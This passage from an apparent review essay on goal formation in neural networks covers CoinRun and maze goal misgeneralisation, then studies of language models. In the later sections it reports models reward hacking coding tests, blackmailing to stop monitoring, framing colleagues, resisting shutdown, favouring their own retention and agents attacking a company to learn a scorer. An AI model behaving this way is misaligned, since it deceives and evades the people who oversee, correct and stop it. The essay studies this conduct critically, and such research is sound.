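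As an invented example, let γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 10. After 2,500 steps, the log odds are 50 × 0.1 − 10 = −5, so the memorising predictor has a weight of less than 1 per cent. After 10,000 steps, the two predictors have equal weight. After 22,500 steps, the log odds are +5, and the memorising predictor has a weight of more than 99 per cent. The general solution appears early because it is simpler, but the memorising predictor replaces it as its small advantage in loss accumulates. Researchers call this transient generalisation.

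The change happens at step

t* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If doubling the number of tasks raises ΔK to 20, the change comes at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. More tasks also reduce ΔL, because the known tasks cover more of the possibilities. If ΔL also falls to 0.08, the change comes at 62,500 steps. As ΔL approaches zero, t* grows without limit, and the general solution could last for as long as anyone trains the network.

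Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear rules, a classification task and an urn task, in which a network is given a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. A memorising network compares the draws with the urns it was trained on, while a general one mostly counts colours. The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using some of the training conditions, and the formula then predicted the networks' outputs very well in the others. For linear rules, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variation on average. But the formula assumes that only two predictors matter, and program length is a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to learn. Predicting the networks' outputs also doesn't establish that the networks contain two separate predictors.

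Wider networks memorised more. In the formula, greater width corresponds to a smaller β, which weakens the complexity penalty. Suppose memorising requires 10,000 bits and the general solution 1,000. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 then lowers ΔK from about 47 to 17, and with α still at 0.5, memorising takes over about eight times sooner. The effect of width agrees with what Raventós and colleagues found in their small network, though they saw no such effect in the larger one.

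The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that long training made networks more general there, and that training small networks four times as long didn't move the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks. Their plots of the drift come from the urn task, so the difference in tasks may partly explain the disagreement. Training length may also matter, since a change that takes millions of steps would be easy to miss. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold isn't a fixed property of the task and the network, and a network trained on a limited set of tasks can be a general learner only temporarily.

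### Models with exact solutions

A single layer of linear attention is simple enough that mathematicians can calculate what training will produce. Lu and colleagues did this for very large inputs, using some steps that they have checked by simulation but not proved rigorously. Without noise, and with long lists and plenty of data, the gap between a network's error on new rules and its error on training rules is 1 − k/d when the number of training rules, k, is smaller than the number of values in each input, d. The gap is zero when k is larger than d. With 100 values per input, for example, the gap is 0.5 after training on 50 rules and zero after training on 100.

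A rule is a direction in a space with d dimensions, so fewer than d rules leave some directions that never occur in training. This explains why the threshold grows in proportion to the size of the input, as it roughly did for Raventós and colleagues. With eight values per input, the threshold would be eight rules, but it was more than 16,000 in the eight-layer transformer. The thresholds probably differ so much because a single linear layer can't store a long list of rules and pick the best match, so it is much less able to memorise.

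Lu and colleagues also found that the amount of training data must grow with the square of the input size. With 100 values per input, the error on new rules can peak at around 10,000 training lists, where the number of lists equals the number of parameters, and then fall again. A researcher who stopped near the peak could wrongly conclude that the network could not generalise. Transformers with softmax attention showed the same pattern.

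Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculated the whole course of training for a layer of limited size. They simplified the layer until its prediction was a weighted sum of its trainable parameters, so that standard equations describe how each parameter changes. With ten values per input, the layer has 110 parameters. When it trained on ten lists, its training error fell almost to zero while its error on new rules rose. With 100 lists, both errors fell. For long lists, the ideal solution in their model is the single gradient step described at the start of this section.

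Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, they found no early general stage when training data was scarce, since the error on new rules rose throughout. But every list in their study had its own rule, so adding rules also added data, and we can't tell which of the two made the layer general. Raventós and colleagues could vary them separately.

### MesaNet and the built-in optimiser

With an ordinary transformer, researchers have to infer that an inner optimiser exists. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MESANET*, built one into a language model. As the model reads a text, each of its Mesa layers turns every position into a pair of number lists, a key k and a value v. The layer then finds the linear rule Φ that best predicts the values from the keys so far, by minimising

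½ Σ ζᵢ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ)

The weights ζᵢ can gradually reduce the influence of older positions, and the second term penalises large numbers in Φ. With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4, Λ = 0.25 and no reduction for older positions, the layer would compute Φ = 1.90. This is the general predictor's estimate for the new rule in the first table, whereas a single gradient step gave 1.5.

The layer approaches the minimum in repeated steps and can stop when the answer is accurate enough, so some passages receive more computation than others. With no steps, it would be an ordinary form of linear attention. The researchers trained models with up to a billion parameters. These models predicted text better than other recent recurrent models and than transformers with the same basic design. Transformers were better at recalling specific information from earlier in the text, and the extra steps meant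 that MesaNet needed more computation to run than other recurrent models. A strong time penalty would therefore disfavour this design.

The 2023 study had introduced an earlier version of the layer, partly to test whether ordinary transformers approximate this kind of fitting. If they do, a layer that does it exactly should improve them. The improvement is consistent with that idea, but a new component can help a model even if the model did nothing similar before. MesaNet is better evidence that inner optimisation helps predict text than that ordinary language models have learned it.

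Building in the optimiser doesn't fully determine its criterion either, because training determines the keys and values that go into the programmers' formula. We know that the layer minimises a squared error, but we would still have to study the trained network to find out what the layer predicts, and from what.

### Prediction error is not a goal about the world

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues called the inner loss of their sequence-predicting networks a mesa-objective. It is the total squared error when a linear rule predicts each item in the context from the one before. This objective is much easier to state than the one used by the network that plans in Sokoban. But it ranks only linear rules, by how well they fit items already in the input, and not future states of the world. The fitted rule also lasts only as long as the input.

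The inner criterion can still be wrong for a new task. After training the networks on sequences, the researchers gave them regression problems written as input, output, input, output. The networks kept pairing each item with the next. With ten examples, this produces ten correct pairs and nine false ones, each linking an output to the unrelated input that follows it. The error rose briefly before it fell, and it stayed higher than necessary.

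This resembles pseudo-alignment, because joining all neighbours was correct throughout training and became a mistake only when the task changed. But the result was only a worse prediction, and the network could not act to influence later inputs.

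## Which goal does a network learn when several earn the same reward?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a network trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. When its task changes, an agent may walk skilfully to the wrong place, whereas a regression network only makes a bad prediction. Researchers study this in environments like the maze with red doors, where two goals lead to the same actions in training but not afterwards.

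Theories of how goals form make different predictions, each of which can be partly right. If simplicity determines the goal, an agent should learn the one that is easiest to express in terms of its input, whatever the order of its training. If the order of learning determines the goal, early goals should persist, and agents that learn the same tasks in opposite orders should end up with different preferences. If training builds local dispositions, an agent's choices should vary with its surroundings, and parts of the same network may even push towards different actions.

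### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using the platform game CoinRun. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. Nothing else earns any reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent could earn full reward by seeking the coin, seeking the wall or always moving right.

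After the agents had trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so it is hard to count how often it misses the coin because of its goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that even this small difference may come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. If so, the standard agent collected nearly all of its coins by accident.

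When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level, including where none had appeared during training.

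In the 2023 paper, researchers made progress without giving the agent any more information about reward. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, and the researchers saved images from the first 50 steps of each. After a further stage that used these images, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 other levels. Evidence that the coin is not always at the end of the level may therefore help, even if nobody tells the agent which of the two earns the reward.

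### Two proxies in one network

Like the Sokoban network, the CoinRun network has one output, the actor, that chooses moves and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. The two share most of their layers and learn from the same experience.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

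The same reward had apparently produced two different proxies in this network, with the actor learning to move right and the critic learning to assign high value to being next to the wall. This may be because they are trained to do different things. The critic has to predict reward, and the wall was a reliable sign that reward was close, whereas moving right was simply what worked for the actor.

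Neither proxy requires internal search. The researchers point out that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

The researchers also tested a proxy that was a means to the reward. Agents collected keys and used them to open chests, but only the chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though they needed only half of them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

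### Choosing training levels by regret

If a few unusual levels can change which goal an agent learns, programmers need a way to find those levels without knowing what the proxy will be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward.

Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of them, and finding it earns a reward of 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training that stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible score can stop with this mouse. Suppose instead that an adversary chooses the mazes to maximise the mouse's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score. The adversary will choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere,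 and the mouse's average will fall to 0. The researchers prove that an agent whose regret stays below a given limit whichever mazes the adversary chooses will also stay below that limit in any later mixture of the same mazes.

In practice, the adversary stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on levels drawn from this store. If ten of 1,000 sampled mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has high regret only in those ten, so they soon make up much of its training. A more advanced version also slightly edits stored levels to produce similar ones.

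The researchers kept the reward function the same and varied how often training included levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. With ordinary random sampling, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner maze unless the goals conflicted in about 10 per cent of levels. The figure was also about 10 per cent for a game of keys and chests, but only 1 per cent for a maze in which the cheese usually sat on a dish. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze when the goals conflicted in 1 per cent of levels. The best method, which edited levels and calculated regret exactly, succeeded in all three games even when the goals conflicted in only one level in 100,000.

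That version used a separate program to solve each level and find the best possible score. Without such a program, the method estimates the best score from the highest one the agent has ever achieved on that level. In the game of keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high score by chance in the levels that mattered, so their estimated regret was low. The editing method then did worse than random sampling.

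Selection by regret also needs levels that separate the goals. If none were sampled, the method worked only when its edits could create one. It assumes that the reward is correct in these unusual levels, which programmers may not have considered when they wrote the reward. Like other adversarial training, it wouldn't detect a deceptively aligned agent.

### The mouse in the maze

In 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained mice of this kind with the cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mice still went to the corner. The researchers then trained other networks with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the mice found cheese elsewhere, but the mice kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

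Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of these networks. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region of a 25-by-25 grid. Alex Turner, who had helped develop shard theory, supervised the project.

The network was tested on about 5,000 mazes that had a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting that it would reach the cheese would be right that often. A formula was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. The greater each distance, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese.

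About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were most active at the position of the cheese. To test what these 11 channels do, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the location of the cheese, along with some other information.

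The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing one value out of 32,768. When they set one position in one channel to a high value, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average probability of a correct step towards the chosen square was about 0.65 with one channel edited and 0.70 with all 11. At 0.65 per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is about 1 per cent, though a mouse that strays can turn back. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

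In another intervention, the researchers recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted the difference as the mouse moved, it mostly ignored the cheese, and in many mazes the effect was the same as removing the cheese from the picture. Adding the difference did not change how strongly the mouse sought the cheese. A difference recorded in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The intervention therefore seems to hide cheese at a particular place rather than weaken a general desire for it.

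### One goal, two goals or many dispositions?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. The behaviour alone doesn't establish this, because a mouse with a single scoring system that valued both the cheese and the corner, with a discount for distance, would also choose between them based on how far away each was.

The effect of straight-line distance counts against this explanation, because a good planner should care how far it has to walk, and the mouse was also more attracted to cheese that looked close but lay behind a wall. This evidence is weak, however. The formula was still right 81.7 per cent of the time without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, while its accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without the distance from the cheese to the corner. Perhaps the mouse learned to seek cheese near the top right corner,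 the only kind it met in training, and seeks cheese less strongly the further it is from that corner.

The interventions are better evidence for separate mechanisms. The researchers made a second set of edits that drew the mouse towards the corner, and these edits could be combined with the suppression of its response to the cheese without either interfering with the other. The network is therefore probably best described as having at least two dispositions whose strength depends on the surroundings, as shard theory predicts.

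Changing one value in the network can redirect the mouse, which then acts as though there were cheese in a new place. The edit changes what the network represents about the maze, and the mouse responds to that information as it normally would. This doesn't reveal a goal slot, because editing a goal slot would make the mouse seek something other than cheese, such as a dish.

### Not seeing the cheese or not seeking it

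A mouse that passes the cheese may not have seen it, or may have seen it and gone to the corner anyway. Better eyesight would help only in the first case.

Langosco and colleagues partially tested whether agents in CoinRun seek the coin by calculating how often an agent would miss it if it were invisible. If a real agent misses the coin just as often, the agent isn't seeking it. Their agents missed it slightly less often than this, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so the coin may have had a small influence on them. But the test can't show whether an agent that ignores the coin has detected it.

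To tell whether an agent has detected an object it ignores, researchers need to look for an internal signal that follows the object even when the agent goes elsewhere, then change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. The maze network does fairly well on this test. Its channels track cheese in different parts of the maze, and editing them redirects the mouse. Failure to detect the cheese therefore probably doesn't explain all of the mouse's trips to the corner, although the signal could be too weak in some of those mazes. Measuring the signal's strength separately in the mazes where the mouse ignored the cheese would help settle this.

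The CoinRun critic is harder to interpret. Its estimate was the same with or without a coin, which could mean that the network either didn't detect the coin or detected it but gave it no weight. A probe of the earlier layers might show which explanation is right.

Researchers can also answer the question from behaviour by offering the agent different choices. Suppose an agent goes to a diamond when the other object is one it ignores, but goes to a cross when offered both a cross and a diamond. It must be able to detect the diamond, so it must be choosing the cross because it prefers it.

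### Colour, shape and the order of training

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so they had generalised by colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced an agent's choices more than colour did. They trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. They then tested each agent's choices between 276 pairs of objects, using 100 mazes for each pair. The result depended on the training object, however. An agent trained on red crosses mainly sought other crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly sought other red things. Black had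 the least influence, probably because the walls were also black.

The two studies used different networks and different objects, so we can't tell why their results differ. Image resolution may be part of the explanation. According to Mini and colleagues, the maze network they studied received a 64-by-64-pixel image of a 25-by-25 grid, or about two and a half pixels across each square. If the agents in the colour experiment had the same view, they could barely distinguish shapes. Brown and Young's agents had 16 pixels across each square.

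Their experiment is also a useful test of whether networks learn the simpler goal. Many of the agents trained in mazes with only one object, so going to any object would have earned full reward. This seems a simpler goal than going to red crosses, but the agents ignored most other objects when the researchers tested them. How simply a person can describe a goal may be a poor guide to how simple it is for a network.

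The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score based on three quarters of the agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties. This looks more like a single goal than the mouse's behaviour did. But they averaged each preference over 100 mazes, so any effects of distance would largely have cancelled out.

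One experiment tested the effect of training order by training 12 agents on one object each, then training copies of them on a second object, which gave another 96 agents. Early goals often persisted. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought blue things and diamonds, although neither had earned any reward in the second stage.

When the two objects shared a feature, the first stage of training also interfered with the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses became more attracted to red, but much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. Its attraction to red already led it to approach the new object, so it had less left to learn.

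### Predicting the goal before training

Brown and Young turned these observations into a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history. In the method, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the object's total reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, and the object's value starts at v, each of its two features gains

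(1/τ − v)/2

Suppose the target is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on red crosses adds only 0.5 each to red and cross.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
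| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method uses these values to calculate the probability of choosing object A over object B as e^A / (e^A + e^B + 1), where A and B are the objects' values and the 1 allows for reaching neither. After training in the order shown in the second row, an agent offered a blue diamond and a blue cross would choose the diamond 51 per cent of the time, the cross 31 per cent and neither 19 per cent. If the training order were reversed, the figures for the diamond and the cross would swap.

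Real features aren't equally easy to learn, and training on one can change the value of another. The full method therefore has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the choices of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Excluding near ties, the method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 87.7 per cent of cases. Accuracy was 77.3 per cent for a version that used only the last stage of training, and 87.1 per cent for one that used both stages but ignored their order. For these agents, what they had trained on mattered far more than the order, although reversing the order clearly changed some preferences.

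These percentages come from the agents used to fit the method, but it was almost as accurate for agents with training histories not used in the fitting. Its average prediction error was 0.151 on the original agents and 0.153 on the new ones, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every outcome was equally likely. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted outcomes for agents with two stages much better than guessing did.

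Researchers can predict fairly well, before training starts, which goal a new agent will learn, but only because they have already trained many similar agents. Before training those agents, they could not have used the method to predict that crosses would matter more than diamonds. They also trained each agent only once, used the same kind of network throughout, and chose the list of possible features themselves. In CoinRun, someone would first have had to think of "move right" and "reach the wall" as candidates, and even then the actor and the critic learned different ones.

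Language models are further from this case because developers train them in several stages, and they begin reinforcement learning with extensive knowledge from text, whereas Brown and Young's agents began with random parameters. Early goals persisted in the mazes, so earlier training stages plausibly influence what a language model later pursues, but the fitted method can't be used to predict which of the model's earlier tendencies would survive.

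## Do goals form that no training signal asked for?

The proxies that agents learned in mazes and platform games had all correlated with reward during training. The claim that constraints alone can create goals is stronger, because it predicts goals that the reward did not favour. Most of the relevant evidence comes from language models, and most of it concerns misconduct or self-preservation.

A finding has to pass three tests to support this claim. The goal must appear without a prompt that suggests it, because a language model will plead for its life if a user asks it to play a frightened robot. The goal must persist across contexts, or a local habit would explain it as well. It must also come from training and not from the wording of the task. The best way to check this is to give the same task to systems that differ only in their training.

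### Reward hacking that spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as getting a program through its tests without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on coding tasks that could be hacked this way. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to hack also reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine oversight. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, a remedy called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked, but their misconduct didn't spread beyond hacking.

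Anthropic used its own training environments, so outsiders couldn't check the result directly. Three groups have since run similar experiments on open models, with different results.

Jose and Stastny trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The model could pass the tests only by hacking, and the prompt hinted at how. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct. Eight were ratings from an automated auditor, and two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain more influence.

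Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. With inoculation prompting, which adds sentences to the prompt, the model learned to hack but scored about the same on misconduct as models that hadn't. The reward was the same with and without the added sentences, so reward alone can't explain the difference in misconduct.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute found consistent reward hacking but uneven misconduct in four open models. One of their most misaligned models framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials, but tried to disrupt the monitoring system in only 4 per cent and gave misaligned answers to 2.5 per cent of a standard set of questions. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in this study.

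Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large open models on a more varied set of coding tasks and left them to discover the hacks. The models also hacked in unfamiliar tasks, but scored about zero on the tests of wider misconduct from Anthropic's study. Telling a model during training that hacking was evil didn't change these scores. The same two models did become broadly misaligned after direct training on examples of insecure code.

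Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. In a new maze task, for example, models would exploit the reward function if they came across it but seldom looked for it. They admit that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more general.

Where misconduct appeared, there is good evidence that training caused it, because similar training without hacking generally produced less. The scenarios gave the models a chance to misbehave but didn't ask them to, so the behaviour was also fairly spontaneous. The evidence for persistence is much weaker, because a model that frames a colleague in most trials but rarely interferes with a monitor doesn't seem to be pursuing one aim everywhere.

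### A new goal or a familiar character?

The effect of adding a sentence that permits the hacks makes more sense if training draws out a character the model had already learned from text. The model could also have learned from text that someone who breaks a rule with permission is a different sort of person from someone who breaks it secretly. If hacking had instead taught the model a new goal, such as gaining influence, it is hard to see why the sentence would stop the model from learning it, since the same hacks would still earn the same reward.

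Jose and Stastny suggest that initial training on text links hacking with broader misconduct. They tried to break this link by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a way to help developers find faults. The model's answers then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after the model learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

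In another experiment, the invented documents said that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. The original model made no such connection, and learning to hack without the documents didn't change its ethical reasoning. When it was trained on the documents and then learned to hack, it gave many more answers based on consequences. The researchers conclude that their documents could create a new association but not override an old one. They tested only one model and used far less text than its initial training had.

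Evidence from inside networks also supports the character explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmful examples. This strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to the models' identity as assistants. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62 per cent of the time. Steering also returned misaligned models almost to normal. When the researchers looked for web documents related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. However, these models had learned from harmful examples, so reward hacking may work differently.

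*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) favours the character account but describes two other explanations. Training on one feature may spill over to others that lie close to it inside the network, or the model may become more obedient and read hostile intentions into its instructions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful fine-tuning partly destroys a model's ability to keep characters apart. After such training, models playing a role gave more extreme answers to questionnaires and were less consistent when asked again. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that Marks and colleagues' persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

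A character learned from text can still have harmful aims. But those aims would come from what people wrote about such characters, so they wouldn't show that a constraint on training had created a goal.

A recent incident looks more like the product of training on scored tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly motivated by learning how the test's automated scorer worked. This suggests a drive shaped by scoring, because the attack was outside the agents' assigned tasks and reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises a score. It doesn't prove that the agents had a stored goal, because they were taking a scored test and could have wanted to understand the scorer only to pass that test. A stored goal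 should also affect what they do when nobody is scoring them.

### Agents short of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simulated world where each agent has a store of energy. Moving uses two units and staying still uses one, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can share energy, or kill others and take theirs. The instructions describe these rules but don't tell the agents to survive.

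In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

The researchers then added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. One Gemini model stopped attacking, while the other still attacked half the time. All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials in each condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

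Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's response to the extra sentence as evidence that its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct, but it is at least as good evidence that the aggression depended on the prompt's wording. The original prompt told the agents that they would die without energy and could kill for it, then asked for their thoughts and feelings. This gives a model trained on many survival stories most of what it needs to continue one.

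In another experiment, researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but complied in only a third of trials when the path crossed lethal poison. Three larger models complied every time in both conditions. Turning back doesn't necessarily show that an agent values survival over its task, because an agent that expects to die on the way would also expect to fail at the task.

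The researchers varied scarcity only after training, so these experiments can't show that scarcity created a goal. Masumori and Ikegami think the models absorbed ways of reasoning about survival from human writing. If so, the behaviour comes from the content of the training text.

### Reluctance to shut down

In a shutdown test, a model is given a task and then told to stop. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, some of which interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how clearly they were instructed to allow shutdown and where in the prompt that instruction appeared.

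Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test of this kind introduced by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. The model has to solve a series of maths problems, but partway through it is told that requesting the next one will shut it down. If it complies with the shutdown, it can't submit its answers. The DeepMind researchers varied the instructions, ran 1,000 trials of each version, and counted how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately.

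| Instructions to the model | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after completing the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure makes resistance look more common than it was, because the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to submit answers early. The fourth row is the most informative about self-preservation, because the threat of replacement should have lowered compliance if the model had a strong wish to survive, but it had no effect. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate for that prompt is probably below 0.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when given the clearer instructions.

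The DeepMind researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive, but they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade's own attempt to clarify the instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Gemini's reasoning also often included the possibility that the situation was a trick, or that dealing with the shutdown message was the real puzzle.

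A commenter objected that this misses the reason for concern, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task has recognised that staying on is useful, and the same reasoning applies to many other tasks. An explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the model only needed to recognise that shutdown would stop its current task, so the results are not evidence that training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. Both positions predict the same behaviour in this test, but only a general tendency would give a model a reason to resist shutdown when it has no task to finish.

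More recent tests also link resistance to unfinished work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of software tasks and gave seven current models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests in three settings, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases. The highest rate for any one model in a single setting was 11.7 per cent. In a smaller set of tests without the check, that model's rate in the same setting was 47.5 per cent, so uncertainty about who sent the request probably explains much of its resistance.

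The models often said that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. A wish to continue existing was not among the main categories of stated reasons, although 8 to 17 per cent of responses fell under "other". These explanations may not reveal the real cause. Messages cancelling the task met the least resistance in every setting, as we would expect if the models wanted to finish their work, but those messages also didn't mention termination.

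The evidence therefore better supports a tendency to complete tasks than a desire to survive. This tendency is also less surprising, because developers reward models for completing tasks. It could still make a system hard to stop, but it isn't an example of a goal that forms without a training signal for it.

### Arguing for an assigned role

Another way to look for self-preservation is to see whether a model judges the same facts differently when its own replacement is at stake. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly higher on average. Each model answered once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the candidate. They counted how often each model recommended keeping the existing system when playing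 that role, but replacing it when playing the candidate.

Most models did this in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would do it in 25 per cent, but would argue against its assigned role just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that models almost never argued against their role, so chance does not explain the bias. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and fell in some models when they reasoned for longer.

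The models favoured themselves without being told to, and this bias appeared across many scenarios and phrasings. But the "self" they protected was whichever role the prompt had assigned. The same model defended the existing system in one role and argued for removing it in another, so it seems to have been advocating for its role, not protecting its own parameters from replacement. Describing the new system as a continuation of the old one also reduced the bias.

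Some older evidence suggests that training can strengthen a preference for avoiding shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed this preference more strongly after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. This comparison at least varies the amount of training, but it measures stated preferences, and according to the 2026 paper, even a choice to keep running doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

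### Do language models have coherent utilities?

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, makes the broader claim that language models develop values of their own and that these become more coherent as models become more capable. The researchers ask a model to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then test whether a single utility function can account for its choices. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores for the three outcomes can match its choices.

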